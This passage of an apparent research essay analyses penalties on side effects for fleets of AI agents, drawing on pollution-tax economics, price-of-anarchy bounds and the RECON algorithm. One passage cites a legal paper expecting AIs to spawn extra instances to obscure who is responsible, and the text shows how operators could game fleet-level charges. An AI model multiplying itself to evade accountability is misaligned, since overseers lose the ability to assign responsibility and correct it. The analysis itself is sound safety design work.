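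They accept Budolfson's verdict on Richard, so the remaining dispute is mostly over a factual question, how much people know. They and Hedden seem to have the better case about chickens. A fleet of AI agents may be more like Richard's business, because the fleet's operator can look up how many copies are running. Hedden also notes that averaging would fail if whoever sets the thresholds keeps them away from expected demand, and he thinks this unlikely for meat because many independent producers supply it. But a company that runs both the agents and the servers they call keeps the threshold away from expected demand when it buys spare capacity. Each agent's expected marginal harm is then close to zero while the spare capacity lasts, and again once the load is well past it.

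### Copies that act alike

The averaging argument also requires the agent's choice to be independent of how many others act. Copies of one model that receive the same instructions may violate this completely. Suppose 100 copies either all call the crashing service or all leave it alone. When they call, each copy's marginal harm is again zero. The telescoping sum doesn't help, because the number of other callers is always 0 or 99, and the threshold lies in between.

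Partial similarity between copies also distorts the average. Suppose each copy calls with the same unknown probability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Before an agent knows its own choice, every number of other callers from 0 to 99 is equally likely, as the telescoping result requires. Once an agent knows it is calling, it has evidence that the shared probability is high, which makes 99 other callers a hundred times as likely as none. If the service crashes at 90 callers, the expected marginal harm of an agent that calls is about 18 minutes instead of 10. If the service crashes at 10 callers, it is about 2 minutes.

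Isaacs and colleagues point out a related gap in their own argument with an example they call Newcomb's Chicken. A very reliable predictor studies a shopper's social media history and produces two chickens if it expects a purchase, and one if it doesn't. Purchases and production are then almost perfectly correlated, but buying a chicken has almost no effect on how many exist, because the predictor has already acted. Similarly, one copy's decision to call is excellent evidence that the other 99 identical copies are calling too, but they would still have called if that copy alone had held back. The marginal penalty therefore remains zero however closely the copies' choices match.

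## Whether a penalty that miscounts harm also restrains too little or too much

Comparing penalties with harm leaves out the work that the agents do. An operator runs agents because that work is worth something, so the best number of agents is the one at which its value exceeds the harm by the most. Suppose each of N identical agents gains b by acting, measured in the same units as the harm, and that society counts this gain in full. When k agents act, the net value is

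$$W(k) = bk - D(k)$$

Penalties restrain the fleet too little if more agents act than the number that maximizes W, and too much if fewer do. W doesn't include the penalties themselves, because subtracting a number from an agent's reward destroys nothing. So a miscount, such as penalties that add up to twice the harm, matters only if it changes how many agents act.

### Why every optimum is an equilibrium

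Suppose k−1 agents are acting and one more joins them. It gains b and pays its marginal harm, so its reward changes by

$$b - [D(k) - D(k-1)] = W(k) - W(k-1)$$

Under exact marginal penalties, when an agent starts or stops acting, its own payoff changes by the same amount as society's net value.

Suppose the best number of agents is acting. W is then as high as it can be, so no agent can raise W, and therefore its own reward, by switching while the others stay as they are. This makes the best state an equilibrium. The proof holds whatever the shape of D. It also covers agents that differ from one another, if we replace bk with the sum of their separate gains and D(k) with D(S), the harm done by the set S.

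But an equilibrium doesn't have to maximize W. No single agent's switch can raise W in an equilibrium, but forty agents switching together might still raise it enormously. If agents revise their decisions one at a time, every revision that benefits the agent making it also raises W, so W rises until it reaches a local maximum, which may be well below the highest possible value.

### Three fleets of 100 agents

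On the slowing service, where D(k) = k²/10, if each agent gains 9 by acting, the 45th agent adds 8.9 to the harm and the 46th would add 9.1, so exactly 45 act. That number also maximizes net value, at 202.5. Each of the 45 incurs a penalty of 8.9, for a total of 400.5. This is almost twice the actual harm of 202.5, but the penalties still restrain the fleet by exactly the right amount.

Charges that do add up to the harm perform much worse here. If each agent is charged the average share, k/10, agents keep joining until that share reaches 9, at 90 agents. Their work is worth 810 and the harm is 810, so the net benefit is zero. This happens because an agent deciding whether to join considers its own share but not the increase it causes in everyone else's.

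Suppose harm grows with the square root of the number of agents acting, D(k) = 100√k, and each agent gains 8 by acting. If all 100 act, each faces a marginal penalty of about 5 and keeps 3, so none gains by stopping. But their work is worth 800 and does 1,000 in harm, a net loss of 200. If nobody acts, the first agent to start would face a penalty of 100 for a gain of 8, so nobody starts. This is the best state, with a net value of zero, and it is just as stable as the state in which all 100 act. The tipping point between them is at 39 agents, because another agent gains by joining only once that many are acting.

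If the gain rises to 12, the best outcome is for all 100 agents to act, with a net value of 200. But the first agent to act would face a penalty of 100, so nobody starts. With the same penalty rule and damage curve, the danger is now over-restraint. At any gain between about 5 and 100, it is stable for all the agents to act and also for none to act. The average harm per agent when all 100 act is 10, so all acting is the mistake if the gain is below 10, and nobody acting is the mistake if it is above 10.

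The third fleet does no harm until the 60th agent acts, and then does 1,000 units. Each agent that acts gains 8. With 59 acting, a 60th would face a penalty of 1,000, so it stays out, and the net value is 472, the highest possible. With all 100 acting, every penalty is zero, so no agent has a reason to stop, although the fleet's net value is -200. Avoiding the harm would require 41 agents to stop together, giving up 328 in gains to prevent 1,000 in harm, and no single agent's penalty reflects that trade-off.

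| Harm and gain per agent | Agents acting in equilibrium | Harm | Sum of penalties | Net value | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k²/10, gain 9 | 45 | 202.5 | 400.5 | 202.5 | right |
| 100√k, gain 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | right |
| 100√k, gain 8 | 100 | 1,000 | 501 | −200 | too little |
| 100√k, gain 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | too much |
| 100√k, gain 12 | 100 | 1,000 | 501 | 200 | right |
| Step at 60, gain 8 | 59 | 0 | 0 | 472 | right |
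| Step at 60, gain 8 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | −200 | too little |

The penalties column does not reliably predict the last column. Penalties that miss half the harm occur in the best state when the gain is 12 and in the worse of the two equilibria when the gain is 8. In the only state with too much restraint, the penalties do not miscount harm, because there is no harm and nobody pays a penalty.

Only the slowing service has a single equilibrium. With rising harm and a fixed gain per agent, W has one peak, and one-at-a-time adjustment reaches it from any starting point. With saturating harm, W falls and then rises as agents are added, so the best choice is always all or none, and the adjustment ends at whichever of the two the penalties push it toward. If an operator adds a penalty when the fleet is already at full strength, the fleets with square-root and step harm therefore won't change. If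 the operator instead switches agents on one by one under the penalty, the result will be zero agents with square-root harm and 59 with the step.

These results assume that each agent can see how many others are acting. An agent that considers every number of others equally likely expects a marginal harm of 10 on all three curves, by the telescoping sum. With square-root harm, it would correctly hold back at a gain of 8 and correctly act at a gain of 12. On the slowing service, it would hold back at a gain of 9, and if every agent reasoned this way, the operator would forgo the whole 202.5.

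Penalties that agents learned in isolation stay the same however many others act. On the slowing service, an agent trained alone expects to do 0.1 of harm, so all 100 act and the fleet loses 100. With square-root harm, an agent trained alone expects to do 100, so at a gain of 12 none of them acts, even if the operator starts all of them together. In these two cases, undercounting harm does restrain the agents too little, and overcounting it restrains them too much.

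### Several peaks in the economics of pollution

Economists encountered this problem with pollution taxes. A Pigouvian tax applies Pigou's rule for road tolls to pollution by charging for marginal damage. In 1972 William Baumol and David Bradford showed that strong enough harmful side effects make the set of things an economy can produce nonconvex, meaning that two combinations of goods may both be possible while a mixture of them is not. As *Land Development and Pigouvian Taxes* summarises their result, this can happen even if each producer's own possibilities are convex, and the economy may then have several local maxima.

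The economist David Starrett traced one source of the trouble to the victim's option of closing down. *La pollution est non convexe* (Mallory 1988) illustrates this with an abattoir that pollutes a river and a brewery downstream. Once the pollution has closed the brewery, more pollution does it no further harm, so marginal damage falls to zero. This is saturating harm with a single victim. The first steps of a clean-up then cost the abattoir money and help nobody, because the brewery stays shut until the water is much cleaner. If a full clean-up costs 60 and an open brewery would earn 100, the full clean-up is worthwhile even though no small step towards it is worthwhile by itself.

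Murty (2006), in *Externalities and Fundamental Nonconvexities*, states the general position. A Pigouvian tax can support any efficient state as an equilibrium, but an equilibrium under such a tax need not be efficient. It may not even be a local peak. The fleet with square-root harm and a gain of 8 provides an example if the operator replaces the penalty with a fixed fee. When about 39 agents act, marginal harm is 8, so the operator sets the fee at 8. Every agent is now indifferent and the fleet can stay where it is. The net value there is about −312, the lowest point on the whole curve. (A penalty recomputed from the actual state would not hold the fleet at this point, because the next agent to join would pay slightly less than 8.)

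*Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set* (2012), a chapter of the textbook *The Theory of Environmental Policy*, argues that a better-chosen tax can't remove the extra peaks. Taxes affect which of the possible states an economy settles in, but technology determines the shape of the set of possible states. When there are several peaks, taxes can even direct the economy away from the best one. Likewise, the penalty on a fleet of agents doesn't affect whether the 60th call crashes the database.

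Finding the highest peak therefore requires comparing totals. Tahvonen and Withagen (1996) studied pollution that becomes irreversible once enough of it has built up. They found that a reversible path and an irreversible one can both be candidates for the best policy, and that choosing between them generally requires computing the value of each path from beginning to end. If pollution starts at a high level, the irreversible path can be best. For the simple fleets above, the equivalent calculation compares W(0) with W(100), or W(59) with W(100). The operator must then estimate total harm for numbers of agents it may never have run.

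### How much a poor equilibrium costs

Paul Burrows reviewed this literature in 1986 and thought economists were overstating the problem. He doubted that external costs generally produce nonconvexities that matter, and added that even where they do, a locally efficient state may be much better than having no policy. Mallory quotes this conclusion to dispute it.

Burrows's point about improvement fits the slowing service well. All 100 agents act without a penalty, for a net loss of 100, while 45 act with it, for a net gain of 202.5. The point would still hold if 60 agents had acted under the penalty, for a net gain of 180. It doesn't help with the other two fleets if all their agents are acting at the start, because the penalty then changes no agent's choice and the locally efficient state is the same as the state without a penalty. With square-root harm and a gain of 12, a fleet that starts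 with no agents acting ends up worse with the penalty than without it, because without it all the agents would have acted, for a net gain of 200.

Mallory's counterexample comes from Quebec. In the 1960s a depot for liquid toxic waste opened at Ville Mercier, in farming country near Montreal. Workers dug its lagoons in sandy soil, so they drained almost as fast as they were filled. The authorities recognised the danger to groundwater and replaced the lagoons with an incinerator in 1972, but highly toxic liquids had already seeped into the ground. In 1982 the provincial environment ministry barred many farms in six municipalities, along with a giant cannery, from using the groundwater. Once contamination passed a certain level, they had to find another supply, presumably a far more expensive one.

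Mallory generalises from this by noting that each use of water, such as drinking, fishing or food processing, ends at its own level of each contaminant. The marginal damage curve therefore spikes at each of those levels and is low in between, much like that of a damage function with several steps. In a diagram with three spikes, the best state has little pollution, and two inferior local optima lie at higher levels. A regulator who starts from no control and tightens the rules only while each small step brings a net benefit never reaches the best state.

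The Ville Mercier case is good evidence that such thresholds exist, but weaker evidence of how much society loses by settling for a nearby peak, which is the point in dispute. Mallory gives no figures for the cost of safe waste disposal or the value of the lost water, and infers from the closure of the lagoons that the government judged the best state to be far away. He also says the question lacks empirical analysis, although Repetto (1987), in *The policy implications of non-convex environmental damages*, had just published a case study of smog control.

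One of the two remedies Mallory discusses is to find the right region with a rough cost-benefit analysis and then make small adjustments within it. He concedes that damage functions are so hard to estimate that even their order of magnitude is uncertain, but he thinks the known thresholds reduce the problem to a choice between a few levels of pollution just below them. An operator who knows roughly where a service fails is in a similar position, and can compare 59 agents with 100 even without being able to map the whole curve.

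### Worst-case guarantees

Computer scientists measure how poor an equilibrium can be with the price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome.

The classic bound comes from Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*. *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (Liu, Chong and Pezeshki, 2016) restates it. Each agent's reward must be at least what society would lose if that agent dropped out, and the rewards together must not exceed the total value to society. If that value is also submodular and an extra agent never reduces it, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible value. The guarantee improves to 1/(1 + c) when the curvature c is below 1. For instance, if the presence of other agents never shrinks an agent's contribution by more than half, every equilibrium achieves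 at least two-thirds of the best possible value.

Marginal rewards meet both conditions when the value is submodular, as *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints* (2022) notes. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) applies the bound to competing generative-AI tools and concludes that every equilibrium among them achieves at least half of the best achievable welfare.

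*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) includes a two-player game that reaches the limit of one half. The game can be pictured as two repair agents and two leaks. The first agent can fix either leak, while the second can fix leak 1 or do nothing. If the first agent fixes leak 1, the second has nothing to add and stays idle. The first gains nothing by moving to leak 2, because it would still be fixing one leak, so one leak stays open although the agents could have fixed both. Agents that care about total welfare can get stuck in the same way, because the improvement takes two moves and the first brings no gain. The bound for such agents is still one half.

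For harmful agents the condition that extra agents never reduce the total value is a serious restriction, because W falls once too many act. Average-share charges on the slowing service show how much depends on it. Each agent's reward is at least its marginal contribution, the rewards sum exactly to W, and W is submodular, yet the fleet of 90 achieves nothing out of a possible 202.5. Vetta's full formula allows for this with an extra term:

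$$W(\text{equilibrium}) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\,W(\text{optimum}) + \sum_i \Delta_i\Bigr]$$

Here Δᵢ is what agent i's action would add on top of the others' equilibrium actions and all the actions in the optimum. In the fleet of 90, each of the 45 surplus agents adds 9 − 17.9 = −8.9, so the sum is −400.5 and the guarantee is a net value of at least −99. The guarantee holds, but it is weak because it allows a net loss of up to 99.

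With saturating harm, W is not submodular, because each agent is worth more to society when more others act. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) points out that without submodularity, there are easy examples in which the worst equilibrium doesn't achieve any constant fraction of the optimum, even though agents receive their marginal contributions. The fleet with square-root harm and a gain of 12 is one such example, since it can settle at zero when 200 is available.

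### When agents are few and large

When agents only decide whether to call the slowing service, rising harm gives a single equilibrium. That result doesn't extend to agents that choose among several shared resources. In *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) studied users who each choose a route through a network and are large enough to affect congestion individually. The marginal-cost toll on a road with x users is then (x − 1)[c(x) − c(x−1)], where c(x) is the delay each user faces. They computed the largest ratio, over all networks, of total delay in the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total delay.

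| Highest power of x in the delay on a road | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best toll that uses only that road's delay function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.10 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 15.55 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 391.00 | 55.45 |

In every row, the worst case is worse with marginal-cost tolls than with no tolls. The best equilibrium under these tolls is still optimal, as the alignment proof implies.

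Their smallest example has two travellers and roads on which the delay equals the number of users. The worst equilibrium has a total delay of 2 without tolls and 6 with marginal-cost tolls. These totals arise if each traveller has a direct road to the destination and a detour of three roads, the last of which is the other traveller's direct road. If both take their direct roads, each is delayed by 1, which gives the lowest possible total of 2.

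Now suppose both travellers take their detours. Each uses three uncongested roads and is delayed by 3 minutes, for a total of 6. A traveller who switched to the direct road would share it with the other, facing a delay of 2 plus a toll of 1. Neither gains by switching, so both stay on their detours. A switch would not reduce total delay either, because the traveller still on the detour would lose the minute that the other saved. Without the toll, switching cuts a traveller's cost from 3 to 2 at the other's expense. The other then does better on the second direct road, and total delay falls to 2. The toll removes the selfish first move that would have led both of them out of the bad equilibrium. This version relies on a tie, but if the detours are slightly quicker, each traveller strictly prefers to stay and the ratio remains close to 3.

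These are worst cases over all networks, and Paccagnan and his co-authors don't suggest that a typical network behaves so badly. They contrast their result with earlier work in which marginal-cost tolls become optimal as the number of users grows on a fixed network, just as they are optimal when traffic is a continuous flow. Thousands of small agents that call the same few servers resemble the many users of a fixed network, while a few agents that each run large jobs across a company's systems are closer to the two travellers.

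Charging by the call can also restrain a large agent too much. On the slowing service, suppose others make 36 calls and one agent is deciding whether to make a block of 10 more, each worth 9 to it. The block is worth 90 and would add 82 to the harm, so the agent should go ahead. But the last call alone adds 9.1, and if the operator charges that rate for all ten calls, the block costs 91 and the agent stays out. The alignment proof requires a charge for everything the agent's decision changes, not the harm from the last call multiplied by the number of calls.

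### Setting the weight on the penalty

All of this assumes λ = 1 and a penalty measured in units of harm. With any other weight, the agents behave as if harm were λ times its true size, so the state that their incentives support is the one that maximises

$$bk - \lambda D(k)$$

On the slowing service with a gain of 9, λ = 1.5 leaves 30 agents acting and a net value of 180, compared with 202.5 at the optimum. At λ = 0.5, 90 agents act and the net value is zero. An operator who noticed that the penalties were twice the harm, and halved λ from 1 to make them equal, would bring the net value down to zero in this way.

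The same correction helps somewhat when harm saturates. With square-root harm and all 100 agents acting, penalties total half the harm, so λ must double to make them equal. Each agent's penalty is then 10, its average share of the harm. All the agents now do better by stopping if the gain is 8 and by continuing if it is 12, which is the right outcome in both cases. But the penalty for the first agent to start rises from 100 to 200, so an idle fleet with a gain of 12 is even harder to start.

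Armstrong and Levinstein's procedure of gradually lowering λ from a very high value also runs into trouble on this curve. With square-root harm and a gain of 8, no agent acts until λ falls below 0.08. Then one agent starts, which lowers the penalty for the next, and soon all 100 are acting at a net loss of 200. Lowering λ in smaller steps wouldn't help, because no λ makes any number of active agents between 0 and 100 stable. The agents then stop only when λ passes about 1.6, so raising it back to 0.08, or even to 1, doesn't undo the change.

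Operators rarely know D, and economists have the same problem with pollution. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, observe that Pigouvian taxes have rarely proved feasible because nobody can measure marginal social damage. They propose choosing a standard of environmental quality, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary, and using taxes to reach it. For a fleet, this would mean setting a ceiling on harm and adjusting λ until the fleet stays below it. If the ceiling on the slowing service is 200 minutes, a λ of about 1.02 is enough, because 44 agents then act and the harm is 193.6 minutes. The operator can find this λ without knowing the formula for D. However, the result depends on how well the ceiling is chosen, and the method needs a stable state near the ceiling. With square-root harm, a ceiling of 500 would allow 25 agents, but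 no λ can hold the fleet at that number.

Many impact measures aren't in units of harm. In attainable utility preservation, λ also has to convert between a proportion of the auxiliary goals' value and minutes of staff time. A single λ works for every fleet size only if measured impact rises and falls in step with harm, which it did not with the leaked customer list.

The step function is the least sensitive to the penalty weight λ. When 59 agents are acting, any weight above 0.008 keeps the 60th out, so an operator could set λ wrong by a factor of a hundred and still keep the system in its best state. But once all 100 are acting, no weight is large enough to make one of them stop.

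## Whether to count one copy, a whole fleet or the decision to add more

A marginal penalty compares the actual world with a baseline in which one agent is missing. But if one company runs all 100 agents on the step curve, it can switch them all off, and comparing against that baseline gives the full 1,000 units of harm. The designer therefore has to decide which agents the baseline removes.

Published descriptions of impact penalties often don't specify whether to count one copy, the whole fleet or the decision to add more. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, suggests comparing the future under the agent's current policy with the future under a very passive one, such as a robot that stands still. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and fifty copies can run the same one, so a passive policy could mean one idle robot or fifty. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which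 is about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes the same ambiguity in how an agent sees itself. An agent might think it controls its copies' actions or only its own, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself.

Lawyers face a version of this problem too. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine that a home assistant launches 17 copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection, and that one of the AIs involved breaks into a defence contractor's network. They ask whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or 18.

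### Removing a whole fleet

Suppose k agents are acting and one operator runs m of them. If the baseline removes the operator's whole fleet, the measured harm is

$$D(k) - D(k-m)$$

The marginal impact of a fleet of m copies is the sum of the last m additions to the harm, whereas penalties on the separate copies count the last addition m times. The fleet figure is therefore larger than the sum of the separate penalties when each added copy does less harm than the one before, and smaller when each does more.

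Suppose a fleet makes up 50 of 100 agents. On the curve D = 100√k, removing the fleet lowers the harm from 1,000 to 707, so the fleet's charge is 293, while 50 separate penalties add up to 251. On the curve D = k²/10, removing the fleet lowers the harm from 1,000 to 250, so the fleet's charge is 750, while the separate penalties add up to 995. An equal share for the fleet would be half of the total harm, or 500. On both curves, the fleet's charge is closer to that share than the sum of the separate penalties is, but still far from it.

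The operators' combined penalty now depends on who runs the agents, even though the same 100 agents do the same 1,000 units of harm in every row of the table.

| Who runs the 100 agents | D = 100√k | D = k²/10 | Step of 1,000 at the 60th agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 operators with 1 each | 501 | 1,990 | 0 |
| 10 operators with 10 each | 513 | 1,900 | 0 |
| 2 operators with 50 each | 586 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
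| 1 operator with 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Penalties are certain to equal the total harm only when a single operator runs all the agents. With two operators on the step curve, each pays for the whole loss, because the service would have stayed up if either fleet had been absent.

The table also shows how operators could game a fleet-level charge. When harm saturates, an operator pays less by registering its copies as separate agents, and when harm rises, rival operators pay less by merging. Arbel and his co-authors expect AIs to multiply the entities involved to obscure who is responsible, as people do with chains of subsidiaries. They add that starting a new instance of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a company.

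If nobody games it, a fleet charge gives the operator the right incentive when it decides whether to run or stop any number of its own copies, from one to the whole fleet. Adding a copy raises D(k) but leaves D(k−m) unchanged, since k−m is the number of agents that other operators run. The charge therefore rises by the new copy's marginal harm, which is what a separate penalty on that copy would be. But the operator can also weigh stopping many copies together, which separate penalties never reward. On the step curve with a gain of 8 per agent, any operator with at least 41 copies does better under the fleet charge by stopping 41 of them.

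On the square-root curve, with the same gain of 8, an operator needs a much larger fleet, at least 94 of the 100 agents, before shutting it all down saves more than it gives up. An operator with 50 agents would give up 400 and save only 293, so it keeps them running. The other operator does the same, and the net loss of 200 continues.

### Copies that the operator replaces

Fleets are often run by a scheduler, a program that keeps a set number of copies going and starts a new one whenever one stops. If the replacement is immediate and does the same work, then removing a copy leaves k agents acting, and the measured impact is

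$$D(k) - D(k) = 0$$

If a scheduler instantly replaces any copy that is stopped, each copy's marginal impact is zero, even when total harm is proportional to the number of copies. A short delay before replacement raises that impact only slightly. Suppose 100 agents each do 10 units of harm an hour and the scheduler takes 30 seconds to replace a copy. Stopping one copy then avoids about 0.08 units in that hour, so the 100 penalties add up to about 8, while the agents do 1,000 units of harm. Measuring the effect of removing all the copies at once has the same problem if the scheduler restarts them all.

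The marginal harm of zero is correct for a single copy, because nothing would change if that copy refrained. Unlike in cases of overdetermined harm, the zero doesn't depend on how much damage is left to do. Holding the other agents' behavior fixed would make the marginal harm nonzero again, but that figure describes a world with 99 agents, which no copy can bring about.

Whoever sets the scheduler's target can reduce the number of agents running. Lowering the target from 100 to 99 avoids D(100) − D(99), and lowering it to 50 avoids D(100) − D(50), which is again the fleet figure. So the charge makes sense when it falls on the operator, or on the lead agent if that agent decides how many others to launch. Competing companies can also replace each other's agents. If a website admits a fixed number of crawlers and others are waiting in a queue, for instance, only the website's owner controls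 the number.

### Launching another agent

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The operator of such a team chooses how many agents to launch and how much each one does, and can often trade one for the other. Anthropic, the AI company that built the team, says that systems like its earlier research system work mainly because they help use enough tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

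Economists have studied the same two choices for polluting firms. Carlton and Loury (1980), in *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities*, write the harm as D(n, q), where n is the number of firms and q is the output of each firm. For AI agents, n is the number of agents and q is how much each one does, such as the number of calls it makes.

If n is fixed, the right tax on each unit of output is

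$$t = \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial q}$$

Here ∂D/∂q is the rate at which total harm rises when every firm produces slightly more and the number of firms stays the same. With this tax, each firm chooses the right output. When new firms can enter, each one adds ∂D/∂n to the harm and pays tq in tax, and these two amounts generally differ. So the tax controls what each firm does when the number of firms is given, but it doesn't in general produce the right number of firms. Carlton and Loury put this down to using one instrument to control two quantities. Their repair is a fixed charge on every active firm, on top of the tax:

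$$F = \frac{\partial D}{\partial n} - t\,q$$

If F is negative, the firm receives a subsidy.

They identify one exception, which is when harm depends only on total output, so that D(n, q) = D(nq). An entrant then adds harm exactly equal to the tax it pays, and F is zero. If ten agents making ten calls each delay the staff as much as a hundred agents making one call each, the slowing service needs no launch charge, however steeply the harm rises with the total number of calls. The charge is needed when the same total activity does a different amount of harm depending on how many agents share it.

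Start-up harm is the simplest case. Carlton and Loury mention a steel furnace that pollutes when it is lit, however much steel it then makes. Suppose each agent launch copies a large code repository from a shared server, which delays others by 2 minutes, and each later call delays them by 0.1. One agent making 50 calls does 7 minutes of harm. Fifty agents making one call each do 105 minutes, but a charge per call collects 5 minutes in either case. Adding a charge of 2 minutes per launch makes the total equal the harm in both cases. Operators sometimes launch far too many agents. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic says that early versions of its research system started 50 subagents for simple queries.

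In other cases, the launch charge should be negative. Suppose a firm with output q does harm of q^a, and the harms add up across firms. A tax equal to marginal harm is t = aq^(a−1) per unit of output, so each firm pays a times the harm it does. When a > 1, the firm pays too much and needs a subsidy of (a − 1)q^a, which is equivalent to exempting a fraction 1 − 1/a of its output from the tax. That fraction is a half when a = 2 and two-thirds when a = 3. When a < 1, the tax collects too little and the launch charge has to collect the rest.

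In an invented example with a = 2, an operator has a job that takes 600 calls. An agent that makes q calls costs the operator 36 to launch and q² to run, since every call rereads a longer history, and does 3q² of harm to others. Costs and harm together are lowest at 3 calls per agent, which makes the right charge 18 per call. But the operator pays 18 × 600 however it divides the job, so it still uses the 6 calls per agent that minimise its own costs. Exempting 1.5 calls per agent, half of the 3, makes the total charge depend on how the operator divides the job.

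| | Calls per agent | Agents | Operator's own costs | Harm to others | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge per call | 6 | 100 | 7,200 | 10,800 | 18,000 |
| Charge per call, first 1.5 calls exempt | 3 | 200 | 9,000 | 5,400 | 14,400 |

The repair doubles the number of agents and halves the harm. A rule that discouraged launching agents would have made matters worse here. Carlton and Loury prefer an exemption to a cash subsidy because a firm could collect the cash and produce nothing. Idle copies of an AI agent would make that even cheaper to do.

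### Charging for the harm itself

Other economists replied that Carlton and Loury should have taxed emissions instead of output. In *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, Spulber (1985) assumes that each of n firms emits an amount e of pollution and that the harm, D(E), depends only on total emissions, E = ne. A tax of D′(E) per unit of emissions, set at the best level of pollution, then leads to the right output and the right number of firms without an entry charge, because a small entrant pays e·D′(E), which equals the harm it adds. Carlton and Loury had made the same exception for harm that depends only on total output.

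Making the operator pay directly for the harm works in the example of the 600 calls. With the 3q² of harm included, the operator's cost per agent is 36 + 4q², so it chooses 3 calls per agent without any exemption.

Kohn (1985), in *A General Equilibrium Analysis of the Optimal Number of Firms*, reached a similar conclusion for a whole economy in which emissions are proportional to output and input prices can change. He presented Carlton and Loury's paper as a counter-argument about taxes on emissions, but corrected this in a footnote to *The Rate of Emission and the Optimal Scale of the Polluting Firm* (1986), because they had studied a tax on output. The two results don't contradict each other, since one is about a tax on the harmful emission and the other is about a tax on the output that accompanies it.

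Spulber also argues that a tax on output is second-best even with the entry charge, because it gives a firm no reason to produce the same output more cleanly. Likewise, an operator benefits from making each call use less server time if it pays for that time, but not if it pays per call and per launch.

He also objects to letting harm depend on the number of firms, since only total emissions can do damage. That seems right for smoke but less so for AI agents. Two agents can make conflicting edits to a repository because there are two of them, when a single agent making the same edits would have avoided the conflict. If the expected number of conflicts depends only on how many agents share the repository, the whole charge should fall on the decision to launch another agent.

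A limit on each agent is a poor substitute for either kind of charge. Spulber shows that if every firm may emit the same fixed amount for free, too many firms enter and total pollution exceeds the best level, even when the limit is right for each firm. A service that caps calls per agent gives operators the same reason to launch more agents.

His result for the emission tax requires each entrant to be too small to affect marginal harm, and a large fleet may not be that small. In *Efficiency in Pollution Control in the Short and Long Runs*, Collinge and Oates (1982) consider a single large polluter. When marginal harm rises with emissions, a tax at the final marginal rate may drive out a firm that is worth having, just as the rate for the last call kept out the agent with a block of ten. When marginal harm falls, the tax may attract a firm that is not worth having. The right total tax is the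 area under the marginal damage curve over the firm's emissions. For the fleet of 50 on the slowing service, that area is 750, the same figure found by removing the whole fleet.

### When an agent's harm can be metered

An emission tax on AI agents requires measuring a quantity on which the harm depends and tracing it to each operator. When the harm is delay, server time nearly meets this requirement because a server can log how long each request keeps it busy, though the price per second still has to change with the load. Electricity and water are also easy to measure because, as Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, utilities already meter them. But Faivre and Cen consider it much harder to separate AI's use from other uses. They also describe the costs of AI misinformation as too diffuse to price easily, and the harm from biased decisions as hard to trace.

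Policymakers therefore often tax proxies. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists proposals to tax data-centre electricity, carbon emissions, the computing operations a company performs, and the tokens it sells. A token tax is an output tax in Carlton and Loury's sense, and it works as well as an emission tax only if each token does about the same harm.

Kohn's 1986 paper gives an example of a proxy that works for one harm but not for others. Diesel generators on ships emit 27 pounds of sulphur oxides per thousand gallons of fuel whatever their size, so a fuel tax is as good as a tax on the sulphur. But the nitrogen oxides, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide emitted per gallon vary with generator size. A charge per token probably has the same weakness. It may track electricity use fairly well, but a command that deletes a database takes no more tokens than one that reads it.

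A deletion like that is an accident, which an operator can make less likely by taking precautions. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, finds that taxing output and subsidising safety, each at its marginal effect on expected harm, gives the wrong result once firms can enter and leave. Making each firm liable for the damage it actually does gives the right output, precautions and number of firms. Billing an operator for restoring a deleted database would work this way, and nobody would need to measure anything until an accident happened. But the result holds only if one firm's accidents don't affect the likelihood or size of another's. Copies of one model that make the same mistake on the same database don't meet this condition.

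## Penalty rules that take the shape of harm into account

When harm is overdetermined, as when several copies of an agent corrupt the same database, marginal penalties may be zero for every copy. An operator can avoid this by computing one penalty for the whole group and then dividing it among the agents. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's algorithm, RECON (Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors), does this for robots, dividing the penalty by blame.

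### Dividing the joint penalty

RECON has four steps:

1. Each robot plans the best way to do its own task, knowing nothing about side effects.
2. A central monitor, which has a model of the side effects, works out the joint penalty for all the plans together.
3. If the joint penalty exceeds a tolerance, a second component divides it among the robots.
4. Each robot plans again. Its task still comes first, and its share of the penalty only helps it choose among plans that do the task equally well.

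The formula for the third step is

$$B_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R(s), \qquad b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[R^{*} + \epsilon + \bigl(R(s) - \min_{s'} R(s')\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here B_i is robot i's penalty, R(s) is the joint penalty in the current state s, R* is the largest joint penalty possible in any state, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The states s′ differ from s only in shared features that robot i controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries. The inner bracket is therefore the largest reduction in the joint penalty that robot i could have made alone.

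If no single robot could have reduced the penalty, the inner bracket is zero for all of them. Every b_i is then (R* + ε)/2, and each of the m robots gets R(s)/m.

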